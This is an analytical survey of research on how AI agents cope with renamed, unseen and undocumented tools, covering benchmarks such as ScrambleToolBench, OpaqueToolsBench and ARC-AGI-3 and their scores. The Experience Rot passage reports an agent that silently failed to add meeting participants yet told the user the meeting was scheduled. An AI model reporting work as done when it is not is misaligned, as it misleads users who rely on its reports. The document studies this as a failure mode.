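In PIPE's two-name test, the agent loses nothing by choosing the old name. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which two tools have the same description but the one with the familiar name is slower or more expensive, so an agent that chooses by name gets the worse tool.

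An agent's dependence on tool names can change during training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through a set of recordings and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered the score with the new ones. Later training closed much of the gap between the two scores. In SciWorld, the gap lasted through all eight passes. A developer who watches only the score with the original names could stop training when the agent is especially dependent on them.

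### What a fall in the score can show

The AgentGym results are good evidence that fine-tuning on these recordings made the models more sensitive to names, because the same models were less sensitive beforehand. They don't show which feature of the training was responsible. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune a second copy on the same recordings with varied names. The AgentBench results are weaker evidence, because they compare fine-tuned Llama 2 models with OpenAI's models, without testing Llama 2 before the fine-tuning.

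A lower score after renaming also doesn't prove memorisation by itself, because new names can make a task harder for any model. *ALIAS* (2026) tested this with TLA+, a language for specifying how computer systems should behave. On tasks the models had never seen, renaming lowered the share of correct answers by 4.9 percentage points for a Qwen model and 1.3 for a Gemma model. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the benchmark fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, mostly because the grading required certain names that the task description never gave.

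Models without the extra fine-tuning can also keep using old names. In AgentGym's database environment, the only renaming changed the standard `sql` label at the start of a block of database code to `query`. Gemma3-4B still used `sql` about seven times per task, although it had never been trained on the recordings. Programmers use that label widely, so the model had probably learned it from ordinary text.

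The choice of new names also affects the result, since an agent that depends on keywords could pass a test that keeps them and fail one that removes them. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, changes only the first word of each tool's name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask` and keeps its most informative words. It also replaces `zoom` with `widen`, which may mislead the agent. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) removes the keywords. It replaces `currency_conversion.get_rate` with `fx_historical_lookup`, because a name like `get_currency_rate` would still reveal what the tool does.

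The agents in PIPE are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest fine-tuned one is a version of Llama 2, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-5-mini, so the results don't show how much a current frontier model depends on names. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models with twelve kinds of disturbance to their interactions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed office tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much under disturbance. With 25 tasks per benchmark, the exact ratio is uncertain, but newer models with equal scores can evidently also differ in robustness.

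### New tools of familiar kinds

A renamed tool still does what it did before. To test whether training carries over to a new tool, researchers keep some tools out of training and try the model on them afterwards. The result depends heavily on how closely these tools resemble the ones used in training.

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took 426 tools from a public list of web services. ChatGPT wrote documentation for them, and language models played the user, the agent and the tool. The researchers fine-tuned two small Vicuna models on the resulting 3,938 examples, then tested them on ten simulated tools and eleven real web services, none of which had appeared in training.

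By GPT-4's grading, the larger Vicuna model improved from 16% to 70% on the simulated tools and from 12.3% to 61.4% on the real ones. GPT-3.5 scored 75% and 72.8%. The individual tools were new, but many did everyday jobs such as looking up holidays, exchange rates or the weather, and the documentation for the simulated ones came from the same process as the training tools' documentation.

A further test used eight image tools from another project. These were less familiar to the fine-tuned model, because Tang and colleagues had trained it only on tools that take and return text. It succeeded in 83.7% of cases, compared with 26.2% for Vicuna without the training. A model trained on 71,000 examples made by the same process as the test cases reached 90.6%.

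Variety in the training tools seems to have helped. When Tang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed but spread them over 400 tools instead of 10, the score rose from 51 to 70.

He, Neville and colleagues (2025), in *GenTool*, varied the user's request as well as the tool. They started with 800 requests that each needed one tool, and had GPT-4o invent weaker versions of the tools. For example, a weak restaurant search might list the ten best restaurants in New York but not their cuisines. The researchers then fine-tuned small models to rank the available tools before writing a call. These are the shares of cases in which their Llama model with 8 billion weights picked the right tool:

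| | Request seen in training | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool seen in training | 88.6% | 91.6% |
| Unseen tool | 92.8% | 80.6% |

The model did worst, at 80.6%, when both the request and the tool were new. That result doesn't show how it would handle a wholly unfamiliar tool, because training had included a weaker version of each tool in that group, in the same format. When the request was familiar, the model did slightly better with unseen tools than with seen ones, which may be because the four groups contain different problems. In the group where both the request and the tool were familiar, training had paired the request with the weaker tool, but the test required the stronger one.

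He and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on memorising tools and don't really understand them. As evidence, they report that the same Llama model picked the right tool in 17.1% of cases after training only on examples closely related to the test, down from 40.5% without any fine-tuning. But the right answer in most of those training examples was apparently either no tool or the weaker tool, while the test usually called for the stronger one. A model that learned the examples well would therefore do badly on the test. The result shows that narrow fine-tuning can teach a model a fixed answer to a request, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion about language models in general.

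### New applications with familiar functions

*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, looked inside the model for an explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications with 473 functions. No training task needed Amazon or Gmail, so the researchers used tasks involving those applications to test the models on unseen tools. They trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

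As a model writes a call, each layer of its network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. After GRPO training, the lists for calls to the same application were mostly close together, even when the calls did different things. The lists for calls that did the same thing in different applications were far apart. The model thus represented `spotify.search_songs` more as a Spotify call than as a search, so experience with it would help less with `amazon.search_products`.

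ToolCompass adds a second goal to the training. A language model first sorts the functions into 14 classes, such as searching, sending and deleting. The training then pulls calls of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. If $z$ is the representation of a call, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_k$ is the typical direction for class $k$, the probability that the call belongs to class $k$ is

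$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\mu_k^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)}$$

The product $\mu_k^\top z$ is large when the two directions are similar, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability responds to it. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability for the correct class, using only the classes of the training tools. The extra parts are removed before the model is used.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The two large commercial models had no training for this test.

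| Model | Training | Other applications | Amazon and Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | GRPO | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GRPO with ToolCompass | 78.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | None for this test | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None for this test | 70.8% | 58.5% |

The GRPO model scored nearly ten points lower on the unseen tools, Amazon and Gmail, but those tasks are probably just harder, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse on them. On FTRL, a second benchmark, the researchers held out tools for subjects such as music and sport. After GRPO, the smaller Qwen model scored 34.8 on the familiar subjects and 60.4 on the held-out ones, and GPT-5.5 also did much better on the held-out ones. Interpreting a score on unseen tools therefore requires a comparison with a model that had no special training on either the familiar or the unseen tools.

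The gain from ToolCompass is more convincing, because both versions of the Qwen model faced the same tasks. The smaller, 4-billion-weight model also improved on Amazon and Gmail, from 56.8% to 64.8%, and made fewer unproductive calls. In one task, the agent had to buy headphones with the cheaper of two gift-wrapping options. The GRPO version made 35 calls, 16 of them unproductive, and ran out of turns before ordering. The ToolCompass version ordered the headphones on its 29th call, after an error led it to look up the correct payment card and address.

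Fang and colleagues also tried the remedy proposed by Lv and colleagues, which alters the recorded runs during training, but it didn't have the same effect. The smaller model then scored 51.6% on Amazon and Gmail, below the 56.8% for ordinary GRPO.

Amazon and Gmail are still a fairly easy test. The agent could look up their documentation, and their functions mostly do the same kinds of things as those in the training applications. The names are also familiar from ordinary text. Fang and colleagues ran a harder test on FTRL by holding out three classes of function (calculating, analysing and identifying) from training. The smaller model scored 56.7 with GRPO and 60.4 with ToolCompass. ToolCompass's gain was smaller than on Amazon and Gmail. There was no model trained on those three classes for comparison, so it is unclear how much leaving them out lowered the scores.

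## Tools without documentation

In most of the renaming tests, an agent could still read a description of what each tool did, even when the tool's name was a random symbol. Real tools are often less well documented. A company's old software may depend on rules that only a few employees remember, and some descriptions in public tool collections are wrong or missing. The agent then has to learn by making calls and looking at the results, as it did with `morv` when it had neither documentation nor demonstrations. Two benchmarks from 2026, OpaqueToolsBench and ScrambleToolBench, test how well agents do this.

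### Undocumented tools and tools too complex to document

OpaqueToolsBench (Hallinan et al.) distinguishes two reasons why an agent may not know how a tool behaves. Some tools, such as `morv`, behave predictably and would be easy to describe, but nobody has described them properly. Other tools are too complex to describe in full. The makers of a search engine, for example, can't predict how it will rank the results of every query, so even careful documentation leaves a lot out.

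The benchmark has three environments:

- **Function calls.** The 150 tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of tool use. Each task has two to four simple tools, such as one that calculates the area of a polygon. The researchers replaced the tools' names with labels like `function_1` and removed all documentation. In two easier versions, they restored either the descriptions or the names of the arguments.
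- **Chess.** The agent doesn't choose its own moves. On each turn it picks one of several tools, which then chooses the move. In one version, each of four tools plays well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. In the other version, three tools play at different strengths: 1200, 1800 and 2400 on the Elo scale, or roughly from casual player to master.
- **Search.** The agent answers difficult questions with nine search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection.

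The chess tools are probably simple enough to document, although Hallinan and colleagues class them as too complex. Accurate documentation for each one takes two or three sentences, and with it GPT-5 picked the strongest of the three players every time. The tools are hard to learn because one move reveals little about the tool that produced it.

### Documentation written from experience

Hallinan and colleagues also built ToolObserver, a method that writes the missing documentation. It works in a loop:

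1. The agent attempts a task with the current descriptions, which may be empty at the start.
2. A second model, the editor, reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the descriptions.
3. The agent tries again with the new descriptions. The loop ends when the editor makes no more changes or reaches a set number of rounds.

In the function-call tasks, the loop runs during the test itself, and the editor has no access to the correct answer. GPT-5 needed 2.2 to 3.4 rounds on average. In chess and search, where every task has the same tools, the loop runs before the test on training tasks, and the editor also receives the correct answers or a chess program's evaluation of the position. It processes ten records at a time, and a final pass keeps only the observations that recur across batches.

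The researchers compared ToolObserver with two earlier methods. Play2Prompt tries out each tool separately before the real task, and EasyTool rewrites existing descriptions without calling the tools. ToolObserver beat them by 18.6% on average. On function calls, Play2Prompt used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of tools, most of which the agent didn't need.

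That average covers very different results. These are GPT-5's scores in five of the settings:

| Setting | Measure | Before ToolObserver | With ToolObserver | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, descriptions but no arguments | Tasks completed | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Chess, four phases | Best tool picked | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, three strengths | Best tool picked | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
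| Search, nine tools | Correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search, nine tools and full search | Correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The gain on function calls was large because GPT-5, with no arguments listed, kept calling the tools without any, and the editor could see from the records what was missing. In the hardest version, with neither descriptions nor argument names, ToolObserver reached 80% and Play2Prompt 44%.

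The chess and search results are much weaker. GPT-5 still picked the best of the three chess players less often than a random choice would, although its playing strength rose from 1572 to 1756. In the last search setting, ToolObserver closed 0.3 points of the 6-point gap to full documentation. Hallinan and colleagues call this a significant part of the gap, but it amounts to about two questions in a test of 747.

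The learned descriptions help explain the chess results. The opening specialist plays well only while most of the pieces are on the board, but ToolObserver describes it as suited to simplified positions, "especially endgames". It describes the weakest player as good at spotting tactical chances and the strongest as solid and defensive, without mentioning how strong either one is. This may be partly because the editor in the final pass was instructed not to mention other tools by name, which makes it awkward to write that one tool is better than the rest. Like the skills that agents wrote for themselves in SkillsBench, these descriptions are worded confidently and are sometimes wrong.

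### Keeping the evidence and stopping too soon

One alternative is to keep the results themselves. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model try out its tools before any task, in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. Software stored the raw responses and later gave the model at most three relevant excerpts at each step. Suppose the documentation lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` but doesn't show what a handle looks like. The model may pass the file's name to `read` and fail. It could learn from a stored response that `open` returns a handle and what one looks like. It would still have to call `open` during the task, because the stored handle belongs to the sandbox.

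On multi-turn BFCL tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75% and used only 9% more tokens, including preparation. When Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with newly collected responses, the average gain was 6.29 points. The agents also had ordinary documentation, so this is evidence that trying tools out adds something to documentation, but it doesn't show how well trying them out works alone.

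Learning by trial also depends on choosing informative tests and not stopping too early. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, gave models 741 small Python functions that they could call but not read. Each model saw two sample inputs with their outputs, tried more inputs until it was satisfied, and then described the function. Claude 4 Opus, the best model tested but now an old one, described more than 45% of the functions poorly. For most models, being able to call the function made no significant difference compared with seeing only the two samples. The models tended to be overconfident and stop early, and some of their final descriptions contradicted results they had seen.

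Newer agents also struggle to learn software from use alone. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), five frontier systems had to rebuild unfamiliar applications after using them only through the screen, pointer and keyboard. The strongest system fully reproduced fewer than a quarter of the requirements. But the systems also had to program the copies, so the failures don't all come from misunderstanding the originals.

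### Hiding everything except the behaviour

ScrambleToolBench removes more clues. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, simulated a computer with 28 functions for jobs such as reading files, checking network connections and decoding text. They hid four things:

- **Names.** `read_file` becomes something like `fn_32e7`.
- **Parameters.** The arguments have names like `arg_0`, and the agent sees the required names and types only in the error message after a wrong call.
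- **Output fields.** The labels in a result are random too, such as `out_c2b`.
- **Success signals.** Two random words stand for success and failure, and the agent has to work out which is which.

Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their ordinary names.

In one example, an agent has to find a passcode. It calls `fn_d588`, guessing that it reads files, and gets an error. It then tries `fn_32e7`, which returns a clue about a system setting. `fn_b2b9` turns out to look up such settings and returns the passcode.

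An episode consists of five tasks in a row. Each task needs four functions and allows up to 100 actions. The functions stay the same throughout the episode, so an agent can reuse what it has learned. Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes in each condition and added three further difficulties, first separately and then together:

- **Moving identifiers.** Before each new task, seven of the 28 functions exchange identifiers without warning.
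- **Random failures.** A valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message. These failures don't use up the agent's actions.
- **Time windows.** In some tasks, one call starts a countdown. The agent then has ten actions to finish, or the environment resets and changes the values it has found.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks.

| Model | Ordinary names | Hidden names | Moving identifiers | Random failures | Time windows | All three |
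|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The fall in the mean from 0.93 to 0.32 doesn't describe a typical model. With hidden names, six of the 15 models never completed an episode, while Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all 20. Those three can evidently learn undocumented tools by trial and error, but they took 81 to 116 actions per episode, up from about 25 when the tools had ordinary names.

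The mean of 0.03 with all three difficulties also understates how well the models did, because an episode counts as a failure if even one of its five tasks is unsolved. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 4.05 tasks per episode on average but completed only a quarter of the episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.85 and never solved all five. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.25 differ by only one episode out of 20.

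In the scrambled conditions, GPT-5.4 quit in every episode it failed, while Claude Sonnet 5 almost always continued until it ran out of actions. GPT-5.4's low score therefore partly reflects how soon it quits, and it's unclear how much it would have solved if it had kept going.

### Finding a function that has moved

When a function moves, an agent can find it by trying other identifiers at random. Toh and colleagues point out a cheaper method, which they call cycle tracing. The functions that move always do so in a ring, with each taking the identifier of the next. A ring of three shows how the method works:

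| Identifier | In the agent's notes | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | Read a file | List scheduled jobs |
| `fn_b` | Ping a computer | Read a file |
| `fn_c` | List scheduled jobs | Ping a computer |

The agent wants to read a file.

1. It calls `fn_a` and gets a list of scheduled jobs. Its notes say that this function used to be at `fn_c`, so `fn_c` must now do something else.
2. It calls `fn_c`, which now pings a computer. According to the notes, that function used to be at `fn_b`.
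3. It calls `fn_b`, which reads the file.

The agent had to make one call to read the file anyway, so the move added two calls. It can recognise each function because the labels in the function's output stay the same when its identifier changes. Each identifier holds exactly one function, so following the displaced functions always leads to the missing one, even if the agent doesn't know the size of the ring or that there is one.

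In ScrambleToolBench the ring has seven identifiers, so finding a moved function takes six extra calls. One trip round the ring also locates any other moved functions that the task needs. Often there is nothing to look for. The probability that all four functions for a task are among the 21 that stayed in place is

$$\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}} = \frac{5985}{20475} \approx 0.292$$

Tracing therefore adds an expected $(1 - 0.292) \times 6 \approx 4.25$ actions per task. Random search adds about 14 calls for each moved function.

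Toh and colleagues examined whether Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 used the method. The next table covers the second to fifth tasks of each episode. The last two columns show how often a model, just after seeing that an identifier had changed, called the next identifier in the trail within three actions, and how often it would have done so by picking at random among the identifiers it knew.

| Model and reasoning effort | Actions per task, nothing moves | Actions per task, identifiers move | Followed the trail | Expected by chance |
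|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 9.8 | 28.7 | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 20.1 | 43.0 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 17.1 | 36.3 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 16.4 | 36.9 | 14.1% | 10.6% |

A task takes at least five actions (four calls and a submission). Toh and colleagues count every action beyond those five as recovery from the move. By this measure, Gemini took 5.6 times as many actions to recover as tracing would have taken, and Claude took 7.4 to 8.9 times as many. But the models also used more than five actions when nothing moved, because they were still discovering functions. If the actions in the first column are subtracted instead, the moves added about 19 actions for Gemini and about 21 for Claude at high effort. That is between four and five times as many as tracing would have taken, and still more than random search should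 take for an agent with complete notes.

Neither model had complete notes, however. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the 28 functions and Claude about 22. An agent that knows 21 functions has only about a 10% chance of knowing all seven in a random ring, so it would usually lose the trail partway round. A target of 4.25 actions was therefore unrealistic for these agents. The rate of following the trail is a fairer measure because it is calculated one step at a time. Gemini followed the trail no more often than chance, and Claude only slightly more.

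More reasoning helped the models finish more episodes, but it didn't lead them to the shortcut. With moving identifiers, the share of completed episodes rose from 0.10 at low effort to 0.90 at high effort for Gemini, and from 0.60 to 1.00 for Claude. At low effort, all of Gemini's failures came from quitting early, and all of Claude's came from running out of actions. With more reasoning, Claude made fewer calls to identifiers it had already explored, but it didn't follow the trail more often.

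Toh and colleagues also gave four models a stored memory with two tables, one of what each identifier seemed to do and one of the steps that had solved earlier tasks. The software added both tables to the input at every step, and the agent could edit them. With moving identifiers, the memory raised the average completion rate by 0.14. With all three difficulties, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0.20 to 0.50. Gemini made 25 exact repeats of earlier calls per episode instead of 38, but it followed the trail in only 12.8% of cases, still close to chance.

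In one episode, Gemini decided to clear its table of identifiers because they might have moved again. Toh and colleagues give this as an example of good memory management, and it does prevent the agent from relying on outdated entries. But only a quarter of the identifiers move at a time, so most of an up-to-date table would still have been correct, and tracing requires the outdated entries too.

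### Persisting with outdated beliefs

Some agents kept calling a function at its old identifier. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, calls this kind of behaviour belief inertia, meaning that the agent holds on to an earlier belief despite what it observes. In one ScrambleToolBench episode, Qwen 3.6 27B had learned that `fn_fc40` searched files. After the identifiers moved, its calls returned empty results. The model guessed that the file might have a slightly different name and kept calling `fn_fc40` with new search terms. Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.67 outdated calls per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93. Some outdated calls are unavoidable, since an agent can discover that the identifiers have moved only by making an outdated call.

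The same thing happens with ordinary, documented tools. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models do a task with a simulated calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the interface and gave them a similar task. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under `attendees`. The researchers then renamed this field `guests`, and the tool's description showed the new name. The agent wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the call but ignored the unknown field, so it stored the event without participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

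Xu and colleagues also tested changes that the documentation didn't explain. For example, the documentation listed priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying which end was the highest. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, compared with 100% for agents with experience of the current version and 23% for agents with experience of the old one. In a test with fuller documentation, more practice before a change lowered success after it, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

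These failures happened mainly because agents didn't check the results of their calls. When agents made an outdated call and then looked at what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Most agents never looked, but Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every change it made and nearly always corrected its errors.

An instruction to check the documentation lowered success from 46% to 29% when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input, but raised success to 99% when it was at the end of the user's request. It made little difference when the documentation didn't contain the answer. In that case, an instruction to check the stored result raised success from 23% to 69%, but the agents needed more than three times as many steps as agents with up-to-date experience.

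Stored notes can go out of date even when the tools stay the same. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers which account belongs to a friend's phone number. If the number passes to someone else, the assistant may send money to a stranger. Ren and Zhang changed the data behind 700 simulated tasks without telling the agents. The success rate of agents that reused their notes fell from 83.4% to 18.4%, below the 68.9% rate for agents without any memory. When software checked the facts behind each note before the agent used it, the rate fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%.

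### A missing ability or a different strategy

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had little reason to look for cycle tracing, so we can't conclude that they are unable to work it out. The completion rate doesn't reward saving actions, and Claude finished every episode with moving identifiers while using about 37 of the 100 actions allowed per task. Trying one identifier after another wastes actions, but it was good enough, and with incomplete notes it may also have been more dependable.

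Some evidence points the other way. More reasoning and a stored table should both make the pattern easier to notice, but neither made the models follow the trail much more often. The models also had four chances per episode to see the pattern. Time windows penalize wasted actions, and both models completed few or no episodes when the windows were combined with moving identifiers and random failures. However, Toh and colleagues measured how often the models followed the trail only in episodes where moving identifiers were the sole added difficulty, so it isn't known whether the models searched differently when actions became scarce.

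*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and the reliable group changed without warning. For each period after a change, Ye measured the share of calls that went to the reliable group, then multiplied these shares together to get a score. An agent that sent half its calls to the reliable group in each of two periods would score $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

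Ye then added a short instruction to keep using the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 had almost the same score at first, but for different reasons that the scores didn't show. GPT-5.5 often called several groups at once, which lowered its score but usually got the task done. It could change its approach when told to, while MiMo-V2.5 barely changed.

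A similar experiment with ScrambleToolBench would involve either explaining the tracing rule to the agent or penalizing each call. If a model then traced the ring reliably, that would show it could carry out the method and had only failed to find or choose it. If the penalty alone were enough, that would also be good evidence that the model could invent the method, which success after an explanation wouldn't prove.

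Agents also ignore much more obvious shortcuts. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted solutions in existing test environments. In over 90% of attempts in AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about unexpected information, though some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating. How often agents used it also depended on the tools in the harness, the amount of computation and the training data, so the low rate isn't a fixed limit of language models.

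There seem to be no published ScrambleToolBench results for models newer than those Toh and colleagues tested. In their test, newer models did far better than their predecessors. With hidden names, the completion rate rose from 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean of 0.03 with all three difficulties is therefore probably a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

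## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

The agents in ScrambleToolBench knew what task they had to complete but had to work out what each function did. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, the player has to work out the goal as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the benchmark in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At the time, the best models scored under 1%. By November one model had scored 100%, but it scored 70.3% with a different harness.

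### Games without instructions

Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player responds to it with one action. There are at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. What each key does depends on the game. A language model receives the frame as text and replies with the name of an action, such as `ACTION1`, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains. To click, it writes `ACTION6` and the cell's coordinates. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

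The instructions tell the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects can block one another or that a shape has an inside.

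In the public game `cd82`, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to copy the pattern shown in the top left corner. A new player doesn't know that the object is a bucket, that the corner shows a target, or that copying it ends the level.

These games are unfamiliar interfaces, but they aren't tools in the narrow sense. A tool such as `morv` does a job that somebody wants done, and its user already knows what the job is. By contrast, a key in ARC-AGI-3 only changes the picture. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the games to the unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools that agents have to use at work. But skill with one doesn't guarantee skill with the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every ScrambleToolBench episode with hidden names, but its preview version scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests also used different harnesses,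 which may explain part of the difference.

### Comparing a model's actions with people's

A program can solve some of these games by trying nearly everything. In a 2025 preview competition, both of the top entries relied on trying as many actions as possible. The final benchmark therefore counts how many actions a player needs and compares that number with human results.

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play each game once. For each level, the human baseline $h_l$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If a model completes the level in $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

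$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

ARC Prize's scoring guide gives an example in which people need 10 actions. A model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The limit of 115% prevents a single shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit too, but the text around it also gives 115% as the maximum.) Only actions in the game count, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score.

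Later levels carry more weight. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a model completes three levels of a six-level game. It matches the baseline on the first and third but takes twice as many actions on the second. The weights of all six levels add up to 21, so the game score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1)/21 \approx 21.4\%$. However efficient the model is, it can't score more than $6/21 \approx 28.6\%$ without completing another level. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

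A model can score 100% on an ARC-AGI-3 game without matching the human baseline on every level, because the formula lets extra credit on other levels make up for a slow one. If it takes twice as many actions as people on the second of six levels and earns 115% on the other five, it still gets 100% for the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless describes 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

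An average person does not score 100% either. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one. It recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. Everyone who tried `r11l` finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried `bp35` did. OpenAI estimates from the same recordings that the average tester would score 48%.

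### Public and semi-private games

Anyone can play or download the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private games, to test commercial models for its official leaderboard. It keeps them secret but has to send them to the companies that run the models, so it asks those companies not to store the data. The last 55 are for a competition in which programs run without internet access.

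A score on the public games is weaker evidence, because developers can study those games while they build a harness. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, and does not accept public scores as a measure of progress.

It is also unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A fair comparison of two models or two harnesses therefore has to use the same set for both.

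### Scores below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of a six-level game at the human pace would score nearly 5% on that game, so the models often failed to get through even that introductory level. In April, the scoring changed to compare models with the median human instead of the second-best, which added only about half a point.

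The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of the two and found three common problems:

- **They saw what an action did but not what it was for.** In `cd82`, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it. It never combined the two to copy the pattern.
- **They mistook the game for one they knew.** GPT-5.5 treated `ls20`, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout.
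- **They won a level without understanding it.** In `ka59`, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did. The second level required the real rule, and the model kept to its theory and got stuck.

Some of these were probably weaknesses in the models' reasoning, but the harness also made it hard for a model to build on what it had already worked out.

### What the two settings do

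In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. It reported the answer in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Models such as Sol write out private reasoning before they reply. ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model's input included its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's first change was to keep the reasoning in the input, a setting it calls retained reasoning.

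Suppose a model playing `cd82` works out in its private reasoning on the fourth move that `ACTION3` turns the bucket, but replies with only the next action. If the harness discards the reasoning, the model no longer has that conclusion on its fifth move. It can work out the rule again from the earlier frames, but this takes time and may produce a different answer. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model can go straight on to working out what the bucket is for.

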